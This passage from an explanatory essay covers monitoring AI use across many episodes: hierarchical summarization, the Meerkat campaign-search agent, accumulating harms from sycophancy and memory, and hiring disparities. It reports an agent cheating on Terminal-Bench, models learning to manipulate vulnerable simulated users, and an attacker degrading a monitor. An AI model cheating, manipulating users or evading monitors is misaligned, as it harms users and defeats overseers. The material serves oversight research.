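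In this example, every click-farm episode involves ads, so a single episode without them would clear a user. Real offenders can mix in other work. Anthropic found one network of fraudulent accounts that mixed its copying traffic with requests from unrelated customers, which weakens the evidence in any one account.

### An innocent user with an unusual job

The multiplication assumes that each of an honest user's episodes has an independent two-thirds chance of including such a click. But someone who tests ad-supported web pages for a living will make such a click in every episode. If 1 in 1,000 honest users has a job like this, then among a million users, those with 30 such episodes in a row are 100 click farms, about 1,000 testers and the five other honest users. The probability that any given one of them is a click farm is 100 in 1,105, or about 9%.

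The probability of guilt is still 9% after 3,000 episodes, because the testers' records still match those of the click farms. A reviewer who keeps multiplying by 1.5 would report 95% after 30 episodes and 99.9% after 40, growing more certain of the tester's guilt each day the tester works. The calculation against Lucia de Berk similarly ignored innocent differences between nurses.

The correct ratio for each new episode takes the earlier ones into account:

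ratio for episode n = P(eₙ | e₁, …, eₙ₋₁, fraud) / P(eₙ | e₁, …, eₙ₋₁, honest)

The more clicks there are, the more likely it is that an honest user with that record is a tester, who is certain to click again. The ratio for each new episode therefore falls toward 1, and the product of all the ratios never exceeds 1,000. To get past that limit, the reviewer needs a different kind of evidence, such as who owns the pages or whether the clicks land on the ads themselves.

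Ignoring dependence can also make the evidence look too weak. The two refunds for one dish each have a ratio of about 1, so the product of the ratios is also about 1, but together the refunds prove that one payment was wrong.

Searching for witness sets creates another risk for innocent users. A collection of 600 episodes contains about 63 trillion groups of six, and some groups of innocent episodes will look like steps in a plan. A group found through a broad search therefore needs more supporting evidence than one the reviewer already had reason to suspect. The episodes may also come from different people. One account that Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller who passed on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. A reviewer who assumed the account had one user could have mistaken these separate requests for one person's plan.

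### Summaries of summaries

Sumers and colleagues developed hierarchical summarization to catch harms, such as click farms, that classifiers of single interactions can miss. A model first condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a summary of a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user wanted, any real-world effects, and details such as the languages used.

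A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report breaks down the types of use, analyzes possible harms and cites representative interactions. The model's instructions define tiers of harm with examples, and the tier it chooses helps determine which reports people review. The model is also told to flag obvious harms that its instructions don't list. In this way the system caught attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

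If a human reviewer agrees that a report looks worrying, they read the cited interactions and also a random sample of the others, because the model chose the citations to support its own interpretation. Anthropic can then warn or ban the user. The most harmful behavior Sumers and colleagues had seen, apart from that of known testers, was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

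To validate the first stage, Anthropic staff compared summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to decide whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. If 4% are too inaccurate, a report on 300 interactions would rest on about 12 such summaries. Sumers and colleagues call the second-stage reports highly reliable in practice, but they give no error rate for these reports and don't estimate how many harmful users the system missed.

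Even well-written summaries can also omit details that matter later, because the first-stage model has access to only one interaction at a time. If the summaries of two refund episodes leave out the order number, the model that writes the report can't determine that both refunds were for the same dish.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, tested hierarchical summarization on agents that carried out harmful tasks, such as disabling a firewall. Monitors that read the agents' actions and reasoning had an average accuracy of 77%. Summarization improved performance by up to 13%, but the researchers still considered the monitors unreliable. Each test was a single task, so the result is evidence about long episodes and not about harms spread across several episodes.

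Anthropic's Clio system also summarizes interactions, but then clusters them across many users. Sumers and colleagues describe Clio as a broad view of usage patterns, whereas hierarchical summarization analyzes individual users in depth. The two methods should therefore miss different things. If thousands of accounts send similar prompts, each user's report could look unremarkable even though the prompts form a conspicuous cluster. Clio could place one person's varied requests in separate clusters, although a report on that person might connect them.

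### Searching with an agent

Stein and colleagues built a system called Meerkat that searches for witness sets directly. A reviewer gives it a collection of transcripts and a requirement in ordinary language, for example that the logs contain no set of innocuous requests whose answers combine to complete a harmful task. Meerkat then works in three steps:

1. It converts each transcript into a list of numbers, so that similar transcripts get similar lists, and sorts them into clusters and subclusters.
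2. An agent receives the requirement, the transcripts and the clusters. It looks for suspicious areas, opens transcripts there and compares them, while giving less attention to clusters that seem harmless.
3. The agent returns the witness sets it suspects, a score for each transcript, and a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive on the whole collection.

The researchers tested Meerkat on collections of about 120 or 600 transcripts. Each collection included six transcripts from a misuse campaign. The researchers measured the ranking by average precision. For each campaign transcript, they calculated the share of transcripts ranked at or above it that belonged to the campaign, then averaged these shares. A perfect ranking would get 1, while a monitor that gave every transcript the same score would get 0.05 in the smaller collections and 0.01 in the larger ones.

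The table gives the results when each method used the open model Qwen3.5.

| Campaign | Per-episode monitor | Agent without clusters | Meerkat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, 6 in 120 | 0.125 | 0.632 | 0.837 |
| Cyber, 6 in 600 | 0.011 | 0.456 | 0.098 |
| Biology, 6 in 120 | 0.054 | 0.572 | 0.593 |
| Biology, 6 in 600 | 0.012 | 0.138 | 0.142 |

In the most diluted biology cases, the per-episode monitor did barely better than one that gave every transcript the same score. Meerkat's 0.142 is a large improvement but still low, since it means a reviewer would open very roughly six innocent transcripts for each one from the campaign.

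The benefit of clustering is less clear. With Qwen3.5, an agent that searched without clusters did almost as well as Meerkat in the diluted biology cases and much better in the diluted cyber cases. With GPT-5.4-mini, Meerkat scored higher in the diluted cyber cases (0.297 to 0.136) but lower in the less diluted ones (0.445 to 0.842). Meerkat had the best score in four of the eight combinations of campaign, collection size and model. The Qwen3.5 results support the simpler conclusion that an agent able to compare transcripts finds these campaigns far better than a monitor that reads them one by one.

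Comparing transcripts helps less when a single transcript is enough to reveal the misconduct. On programming tasks that agents could pass only by cheating, Meerkat scored 0.887 with 100 transcripts per collection, and the per-episode monitor scored 0.793. On a second cheating test with collections of the same size, the monitor scored slightly higher than Meerkat, 0.521 to 0.481. On a test of covert sabotage, Meerkat scored 0.86 and the monitor scored 0.84.

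More computation can make a hard search more likely to succeed. On one diluted cyber case, Stein and colleagues ran Meerkat ten times at each of four levels of effort and counted a run as a success if its ranking beat chance. With 13 times as much reasoning, successes rose from one run in ten to five in ten, though the size of the gain is uncertain with so few runs. Most runs either clearly succeeded or clearly failed. An overseer could repeat the search several times, but would still have to check the leads to learn which runs had succeeded.

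Meerkat also found cheating that the researchers had not planted. The top entry on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a command line, had a pass rate of 81.8%. Its developers' software gave the agent a file of extra instructions before each task, and on at least two tasks this file contained the correct answer. The researchers replaced every result whose transcript mentioned the file with the result of the next-best entry that used the same model. The pass rate fell to 71.7%, which would put the entry in 14th place. The drop probably overstates the effect of cheating, because many of the files seemed to contain only ordinary guidance, and the researchers confirmed cheating in nine transcripts. Any one of those nine would have exposed the cheating, so Meerkat was useful here mainly for finding such a transcript among hundreds of others.

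### Privacy, cost and remaining misses

To find a witness set that one person produced, a reviewer usually has to know which episodes came from that person. Stein and colleagues assume that logs are anonymous, but warn that someone could use a collection of transcripts to link requests from the same people. Removing names therefore protects users only partly, and it makes campaigns harder to find. Anthropic restricts access to summaries in the same way as access to the original conversations. This is sensible because a report on months of requests may reveal more about a person than any one conversation does.

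Joint review can also expose private information about people who never chose to use the system. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. Investigators looking into the copying saw passwords, confidential company documents and surveillance footage of a particular person in these requests.

Summaries reduce the amount of text that must be read to compare episodes, but a model still has to read every transcript once to write them. If an episode averages 50,000 tokens and its summary 300, a report on 300 episodes requires comparing 90,000 tokens of summaries instead of 15 million tokens of transcripts. A company could reduce compute further by summarizing only the episodes that a lightweight classifier flags, but the members of a witness set may be episodes that no per-episode classifier would flag.

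Real deployments are also much harder to search than the test collections. Six campaign episodes among 600 are 1% of the total. Six in a million would be much rarer, and Meerkat's performance already fell sharply between 120 and 600 transcripts. An attacker who knows how Meerkat groups transcripts can lower it further. In a test on ten cases, such an attacker reduced its average precision from 0.10 to 0.01.

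The evidence for some harms is spread across several companies. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and an image model for profile pictures. Anthropic shared its findings with the other companies involved, but each company could search only its own transcripts.

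## Harms that build up over one person's use

Overseers can read a user's history for signs of what the user is doing, as with the click farm, and of what the system is doing to the user. Li and colleagues describe a hypothetical person who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and contains nothing prohibited. But over several sessions, the assistant keeps validating the same account and learns which explanations the person accepts. The person may gradually find it harder to consider other explanations, such as that a friend forgot to call. A reviewer who looks only at single replies could miss this pattern.

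### More than a count of small failures

Accumulative harm is harm that develops through the repetition, order, persistence or feedback of a person's dealings with an AI system. A count of small failures is simpler. It gives each episode a score h and adds the scores up:

total = h(e₁) + h(e₂) + … + h(eₙ)

To describe accumulative harm, one also needs the person's state s, which includes their beliefs, habits and relationships. Each episode changes the state:

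sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, eₜ)

The cumulative harm is the difference between the person's final state and the state they would otherwise have been in. This difference can be large even if the harm from each episode, h, is zero.

Adding up the episodes gives the same total in any order, but the order can change the final state. A person who trusts the assistant is more likely to share private details, so a request that fails in the first week may succeed in the tenth. Repeating an answer can make it seem more credible, even though the tenth reply is no worse than the first. An assistant with memory can carry a mistaken assumption from one session into the next. A later reply can also repair earlier damage, for example by suggesting that the person ask the friend what happened.

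These effects are hard to study from logs because each message a person sends depends on the assistant's previous reply. Replaying the old messages to a better assistant wouldn't show a developer what it would have achieved, since the person would have written different messages to it. Transcripts also leave out most information about how the person is doing, so even a complete history of use may not reveal whether someone has stopped seeing their friends. Misuse campaigns differ in this respect, because all the episodes together may be enough to prove the campaign.

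*Affective AI Safety* (2026) argues that long-term harms differ in kind from those of one conversation, partly because the timescale affects whether the person can notice the harm. Someone whose expectations of friendship have shifted may judge the assistant by the new expectations, so asking users whether they are satisfied is a poor way to check for these harms.

### The trajectory neglect thesis

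Li and colleagues use the name "trajectory neglect" for underestimating harms that depend on histories of use. Their argument has four main premises:

1. Some harms depend on a history of use and can occur without any unacceptable reply.
2. Safety assessments concentrate on catastrophic scenarios, single outputs and identifiable incidents.
3. Such assessments can miss harms that depend on histories.
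4. A harm that is harder to see is not therefore less serious.

They conclude that an assessor who has found no unacceptable reply in a sample can't infer that a system is safe for sustained use.

The first premise rests partly on research on social media. For example, one study found that positive feedback on expressions of moral outrage made users more likely to express outrage later. Li and colleagues use such findings to identify mechanisms worth investigating in AI, without assuming that the effects are the same.

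They give reasons for the second premise, that assessors neglect histories, but don't count how many do. A gradual loss of confidence doesn't leave a record that can be copied and inspected, as a dangerous answer does. It is also hard to attribute, and measuring it requires choosing an outcome, a baseline and a duration. Some researchers, including staff of the UK AI Security Institute, have still made these choices.

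The third premise is more convincing for effects than for causes. Nobody can tell from one reply that a person's trust in friends has declined over three months, but a careful reader may see that the reply endorses the person's account without good grounds. If long-term studies show that such replies do damage, a rule against them, applied to each episode, could prevent that damage. The premise therefore supports studying people over time, but it doesn't show that every safeguard needs access to their histories.

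The fourth premise is true, but it doesn't follow that the neglected harms are large. Li and colleagues claim only that low visibility is a bad reason to ignore accumulative harms, not that these harms are as severe as existential threats.

An assessor reviewing a user's history has to specify in advance which changes in the user would be adverse, because not every change is a harm. People often seek advice in order to change, and an assistant may make someone more confident or less lonely. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants who used a chatbot daily for a week felt less lonely after each session, although loneliness also fell in the control group.

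A longer record of a person's use does not prove causation. If a person becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the person may be using it because they are isolated, or both. An experiment that randomly assigns people to different assistants can settle which, but another six months of transcripts would not.

### Experiments lasting several weeks

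Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran an experiment with 1,364 US adults. Over three weeks, participants had 12 conversations about personal matters with an AI that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral or one that challenged them. A fourth group used no assigned AI. All three assistants ran on GPT-4o and kept no memory between conversations. The researchers chose topics where affirmation could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

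Participants who used the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral AI. They also became almost as inclined to seek advice from the AI as from close friends and family, with a gap 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group. The two groups did not differ measurably in time spent with other people, intellectual humility, or how understood they felt by other people.

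These effects are small. If satisfaction is roughly normally distributed, a random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time. The experiment was large enough to detect this difference, but the difference is too small to tell whether a sycophantic assistant made a particular user less satisfied.

The experiment also provides only partial evidence that harms accumulate. The shift in where people would seek advice appeared early and persisted, whereas an accumulating effect would grow. Of the measures taken after each session, only feeling understood by the AI increased over time, and it increased faster with the sycophantic AI. In a separate experiment with 592 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single sycophantic conversation led people to expect that a friend or relative would take more effort to understand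 them.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues provide a better test because they compared repeated use with a single exposure. They made an open model warmer or colder by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in its internal activations. The warmer versions encouraged a relationship with the user, for example by simulating emotion and disclosing more about themselves over time. In one trial, 2,028 UK adults each talked with one of five versions every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

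The relationship-seeking versions were at first 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session this advantage had shrunk to 4 points. Participants in all groups reported more sadness when conversations ended, and the increase was steeper with the warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern known from addiction research. About 23% of participants wanted the AI more while liking it less. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person fitted this pattern.

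After a month of conversations, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship. A single conversation had no significant effect a month later, which suggests that repetition matters, although the researchers didn't assign people to the two trials at random. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so part of it may be a reaction to the end of the study.

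The relationship-seeking versions made people want the AI more but had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health. People who had discussed emotional topics for a month had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Comparison with the single-exposure trial suggests that this was because the political conversations had helped, not because the emotional ones had done direct harm.

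*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers varied whether people used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether conversations were open-ended, personal or impersonal. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. They found no significant effect of any assigned condition, but participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes regardless of which condition they were in.

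The two trials' results may be compatible. With about 327 people per conversation type, Fang and colleagues would probably have missed an effect as small as 0.06 standard deviations. Fang and colleagues also varied the voice and the subject, whereas Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly the model sought a relationship. Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots more heavily. A trial could test this by randomly encouraging some participants to use the chatbot less.

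There is much less evidence about longer periods. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) surveyed 114 adults a year after a five-week experiment in which self-reported dependence had not measurably increased. People who had been more motivated to use AI, whether for escape, company, entertainment or practical help, had more problematic use a year later. What they used it for explained more of this association than how often they used it, and turning to AI to manage feelings was the main warning sign. But the study measured problematic use only in this later survey, so it couldn't show how much of it had developed during the year.

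Trials with ordinary adults are also unlikely to capture rare, severe outcomes. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 14-year-old boy who became intensely attached to a companion chatbot over ten months, grew isolated from family and friends, and died by suicide in 2024. A lawsuit blamed the chatbot. A single case can't establish how often such outcomes happen or what causes them, but a month-long trial of 2,000 monitored adults would be very unlikely to include one like it.

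### A million and a half conversations

Studies of real conversations avoid some of the problems with experiments but can't always track individual users over time. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a privacy-preserving system to analyze 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort a user's beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their own values.

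Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Some conversations showed signs that harm had actually occurred. Users sent messages Claude had written for them, then returned to say they regretted it and that "it wasn't me".

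Sharma and colleagues judged each conversation separately, and privacy restrictions prevented them from connecting one user's conversations. They can detect harm that builds up within a long conversation, and in most groups of conversations that distorted beliefs, the distortion escalated. But they can miss harm that builds up across separate conversations. Suppose someone asks Claude to write one text message to their partner every day for a year. Each of the 365 short conversations might look like minor help, while the full history would show that the person no longer writes to their partner without Claude's help.

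As with the false refund claims, the overall rate doesn't show whether the cases are spread across users or concentrated among a few. If every conversation had the same 0.076% chance of severe potential to distort beliefs, a person with 500 conversations would have a 32% chance of at least one. That pattern would call for changes to ordinary replies. If a few vulnerable users account for most cases, finding and helping them would matter more. To tell the two patterns apart, researchers need to group conversations by user, which they can do without learning who the users are.

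### Agents that remember and act

Most of this evidence concerns chat assistants, not agents that take actions. Wang and colleagues found 54 cases of unhealthy dependence among 695 publicly reported incidents, but only five involved highly autonomous systems. The low count doesn't show that dependence on agents is rare, since the incidents come from public reports. Dependence takes a different form when a system acts for its user. In one of the five cases, a driver had relied on Tesla's Autopilot for months. On his final trip, his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was engaged.

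A similar decline in supervision may occur with programming agents. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in each reviewer's earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones, and comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

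Yu and colleagues favor habituation among reviewers as the explanation, but acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved, which would make approving more of it reasonable. One could test between these explanations by giving new and experienced reviewers code with the same planted faults, much as Anthropic planted a dangerous command for its testers to review. If experienced reviewers caught fewer of the faults, better code could not be the whole explanation. Their decline would matter even if every approval so far had been correct, because they might miss the next serious fault.

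An agent's memory can also carry influence from one episode to the next. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models in two agent systems that write notes for their own later use. In one task, a scripted user insists that throwing away belongings is never right and asks for a keep-everything method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent notes this preference. In a new chat, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client, without mentioning the method, and the agent tells the client to catalog every item under Sentimental Archiving.

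When an agent had saved the user's claim, its later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs, compared with 35.6% when it had not. This gap may overstate the effect of the notes, because an agent may be more likely to save claims it was already inclined to accept. But when Mao and colleagues strongly instructed one model not to save such claims, its failure rate fell to that of runs without a saved note. In 38.8% of runs, the note also stated the claim with more authority than the user had, so an opinion could appear as a fact or a rule.

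The users were scripts, so these results show how agents behave, not whether people are harmed. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) similarly reports that memory systems may make models more sycophantic across sessions. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, however, giving the model access to earlier chats mostly had no effect on participants, although they clearly noticed that it remembered them.

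Notes also make part of the accumulation easier to review, because a reviewer can inspect each note when the agent saves it, while the change in a person may leave no record. The reviewer could reject "discarding belongings is wrong" and keep "the user said they dislike discarding belongings". Mao and colleagues found that editing the stored note worked better than correcting the agent in conversation, though the improvement was modest. In one of the two systems, failures fell from 36.3% to 30.3%.

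### Rewarding long-run outcomes

Rewarding a model for each reply seems to be a mistake if harm builds up over months, because users often like the replies that cause concern. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. In Ibrahim and colleagues' preference trial, 54.6% of 500 people chose the sycophantic AI over the neutral and challenging ones. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences used in training overestimate how much people will like a relationship-seeking model later. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too sycophantic.

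An obvious remedy is to reward the model for how its users are doing months later. This can correct the error but also create a new incentive. Suppose users rate an assistant out of 10 every week for 12 weeks, and the developer can train the assistant to behave in one of three ways.

| Behavior | Rating in weeks 1–3 | Rating in weeks 4–12 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives balanced advice | 7 | 7 | 84 |
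| Gives reassurance that users come to regret | 8 | 4 | 60 |
| Discourages users from confiding in anyone else | 6 | 9 | 99 |

A reward for the immediate rating favors reassurance, which starts with the highest rating, an 8. A reward for the total rating correctly favors balanced advice over reassurance, but it favors discouraging other contacts over both. Discouraging other contacts gets 6s for the first three weeks, and its ratings rise only once users have lost the people they might have compared the assistant with. An assistant trained on immediate ratings would therefore have no reason to do it.

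In 2020, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike described this kind of incentive in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They were concerned with systems, such as content recommenders, that can improve their results by changing their users instead of serving them better. Their simple simulations showed that the incentive can emerge even when each learner is rewarded only for immediate results, if an outer process keeps copying the learners that do best over time. A company could create such a process by training on single replies but releasing whichever version keeps the most users after three months.

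Immediate feedback isn't safe either. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others normally. An overseer who read a random sample of conversations would have found mostly good behavior. Short and long horizons therefore both carry risks, and a long horizon adds the incentive to change someone now for a reward later.

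Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proposed a compromise in *MONA* (2025). The model optimizes each step only for an overseer's immediate approval, and the overseer considers the likely long-run consequences before approving. Rewards from later outcomes don't flow back to earlier steps, so training gives the model no incentive to change the user now in order to earn more reward later. An overseer who foresees that discouraging the user from talking to other people would isolate them can disapprove immediately. But an overseer won't penalize a harm they don't foresee. The researchers also tested the method only on small tasks such as programming and loan decisions, not on people over several months.

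Long-run studies can supply some of the missing foresight. If a trial shows that unconditional affirmation lowers satisfaction with friends, the developer can tell overseers to give lower ratings to replies that contain it. Training then discourages a behavior that people have examined and understood, instead of rewarding whatever raises a satisfaction score. Existing training may not provide this protection. Sharma and colleagues tested 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, and found that selecting replies with a standard model of human preferences did not substantially change the share that were disempowering.

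Repeatedly measuring a long-run outcome can turn into optimizing for it. Suppose versions of an assistant benefit users equally and differ only in how much they lead users to give flattering survey answers. If scores are normally distributed, the higher-scoring of two versions would exceed the average by about 0.6 standard deviations, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 by about 3.2. All of that apparent improvement would come from influencing the answers. A developer who uses the survey to reject one clearly harmful version selects for this influence much less strongly than one who automatically searches for the highest score.

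To keep a measure informative, a developer could randomly assign consenting users to the current and new versions, follow both groups for several months, and have an outside team hold the results. That team would specify the adverse outcomes in advance and include some that don't depend on users' opinion of the assistant, such as seeing friends less often. The team could stop a release and explain the harm it had found, but the developer would never use the scores in the reward or to rank candidate versions.

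## Unequal treatment and uniform output across a population

A study that follows one user for months can show how an agent affects that user, but not whether it treats other people better or gives everyone much the same thing. Suppose a bank's agent approves 60% of loan applications from one district and 45% from another. A reviewer may find a sound reason for each refusal, such as irregular income, and still miss the gap, which appears only when the decisions are looked at together. Similarly, nobody can tell from one cover letter that the agent has written 10,000 others like it. *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (Thomas and Bartolo, 2022) compares collective harms from algorithms to a refinery's emissions, which may each do little damage but add up. The comparison fits an overspent budget, where small amounts accumulate, better than a gap between groups, which later decisions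 can close.

### The four-fifths rule

US employment law has a standard measure of disparity, the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If an employer's agent recommends 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 45 of 100 from another, the ratio of the two rates is 45% / 60% = 0.75. Under guidelines from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024 edition), federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of "adverse impact". Under the same guidelines, a smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap of 15 points or more among these 200 applicants only about 3% of the time. If the agent instead recommended 12 of 20 and 9 of 20,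 the ratio would still be 0.75, but chance could easily explain the gap.

The ratio also depends on which outcome the overseer counts. If a bank approves 98% of one group and 96% of another, the approval rates are nearly equal, with a ratio of 0.98, but the second group is refused twice as often. An overseer of an agent that rarely refuses anyone should therefore compare refusal rates as well.

The rule may not last. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. The opinion lacks the force of law, so employers can still be liable for unequal outcomes, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The EEOC also plans to rescind the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went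 to the White House for review, and the National Law Review reports that the agency projected final action for November 2026. The ratio would remain a convenient measure of disparity even without the guidelines.

### Berkeley's admissions

In 1973 the graduate school of the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The women's admission rate was 0.78 times the men's, just under four-fifths. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975) looked for the departments responsible and found few. The table gives the figures for the six largest departments.

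| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Women's rate / men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 512 of 825 (62%) | 89 of 108 (82%) | 1.33 |
| B | 353 of 560 (63%) | 17 of 25 (68%) | 1.08 |
| C | 120 of 325 (37%) | 202 of 593 (34%) | 0.92 |
| D | 138 of 417 (33%) | 131 of 375 (35%) | 1.06 |
| E | 53 of 191 (28%) | 94 of 393 (24%) | 0.86 |
| F | 22 of 373 (6%) | 24 of 341 (7%) | 1.19 |
| All six | 1,198 of 2,691 (45%) | 557 of 1,835 (30%) | 0.68 |

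Women's admission rate is far below four-fifths of men's in the bottom row, which combines the departments, but not in any individual department. The only department with a gap that large is A, where men had the lower rate. Just over half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. The data are a standard example of Simpson's paradox.

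Bickel and colleagues concluded that admissions committees had not, in general, discriminated against women. The overall figure was still correct. Women did get into Berkeley less often than men, and a university that wanted to change that could have created more places in the fields women applied to. But the departmental figures are more relevant to a complaint about admissions decisions, because departments made those decisions.

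A comparison within departments can also hide discrimination if the accused party decided who went into each department. Suppose a recruitment agent steers men toward an office job that accepts 60% of applicants and women toward a warehouse job that accepts 20%. Within each job, men and women succeed equally often, so an overseer who compares them job by job finds nothing wrong. The steering shows up only when the overseer combines the results for both jobs. Before choosing a grouping, the overseer has to check whether the agent influenced who was in each group.

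### Four million applications

Dividing the data made the disparity at Berkeley disappear, but it revealed one in a large set of real hiring decisions. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained about 4 million applications that the company pymetrics had assessed for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how current employees played from how other people did, then used it to decide which applicants to recommend. These were not language models, but the measurement problem is the same.

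Across all applications, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Of the 772 positions with enough data to examine individually, about 82 showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Those positions received more than a quarter of Black applicants' applications. The count was 136 before the researchers corrected for the adverse impact that would appear by chance in some of the 772 comparisons.

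Overall rates can hide such gaps. Bommasani and colleagues describe a hypothetical vendor that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, yet whose overall rates for men and women could be identical. They argue for judging each position separately, as the EEOC does for ordinary employers. New York City requires audits of hiring algorithms, but the worked example in its guidance appears to merge data from all of a vendor's clients. Merging the data this way would have cleared pymetrics.

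### Changing only the name

Paired tests can reveal unequal treatment that would otherwise show up only in a large set of decisions. A tester submits two applications that are identical except for a name that suggests a different race or sex, and compares the answers. Economists have tested human employers this way for decades. As with the scheduling assistant, two episodes can be enough to prove a breach if the agent behaves predictably.

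In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models for racial bias in hiring. They used about 6,000 real US job postings and gave each model 24,024 pairs of invented candidates, one with a distinctively white name and one with a distinctively Black name. The model had to decide whether to offer a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, chose white candidates 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black candidates by 0.4 to 3 points, and four showed no clear difference. A human overseer who relied on the GPT-3.5-turbo result would look for bias in the wrong direction in most of the later models.

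A small number of pairs would not have revealed any of this. GPT-3.5-turbo gave both candidates the same answer in 94.2% of pairs. Among the rest, it favored the white candidate in 953 and the Black candidate in 443. A reviewer who examined ten pairs would have had a 55% chance of seeing no difference. In any one pair that did differ, the model would have favored the Black candidate about a third of the time. By a standard calculation, detecting the 2.12-point gap reliably takes about 1,000 pairs. A single pair can therefore show that a name changed a decision, but measuring the disparity between groups requires comparing rates across many pairs.

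Paired tests have other limits. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five recent models on hiring, lending and medical triage with more than 40,000 requests. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a difference that survived correction for multiple testing. Further data ruled out a ranking penalty in hiring as large as one an earlier study had reported for charitable aid, but the lending and triage tests were too imprecise to rule one out. When four identical applications appeared side by side under different names, the models always ranked them equal. They also ranked applications equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. But when asked afterward what such a request was for, the models usually said it was a test of fairness or bias. Equal rankings in these side-by-side tests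 are weak evidence of how a model treats applicants who differ in ordinary ways.

Even a careful test can reproduce Berkeley's problem. In one part of the study, rewording the instructions seemed to lower Black candidates' scores by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But the groups being compared had seen different applications, and on the applications they shared, the effect was 0.01 points. The wording of the job advertisement can matter more. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive language led some models to favor non-white candidates, while language about cultural fit led some to penalize them. An agent that shows no bias with one advertisement may therefore show bias with another.

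A paired test also detects only the influence of whatever the tester changes. The pymetrics models scored how people played games and never used a name, so swapping names could not have changed a score. The disparities arose from other features of the applicants. An agent that marks down gaps in employment could treat both applicants in every pair alike and still reject women more often, if women have more gaps. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the gaps predict how well someone does the job. Paired tests work well for checking whether an agent responds directly to a trait, but an overseer also needs the selection rates of real applicants.

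### Better work that looks more alike

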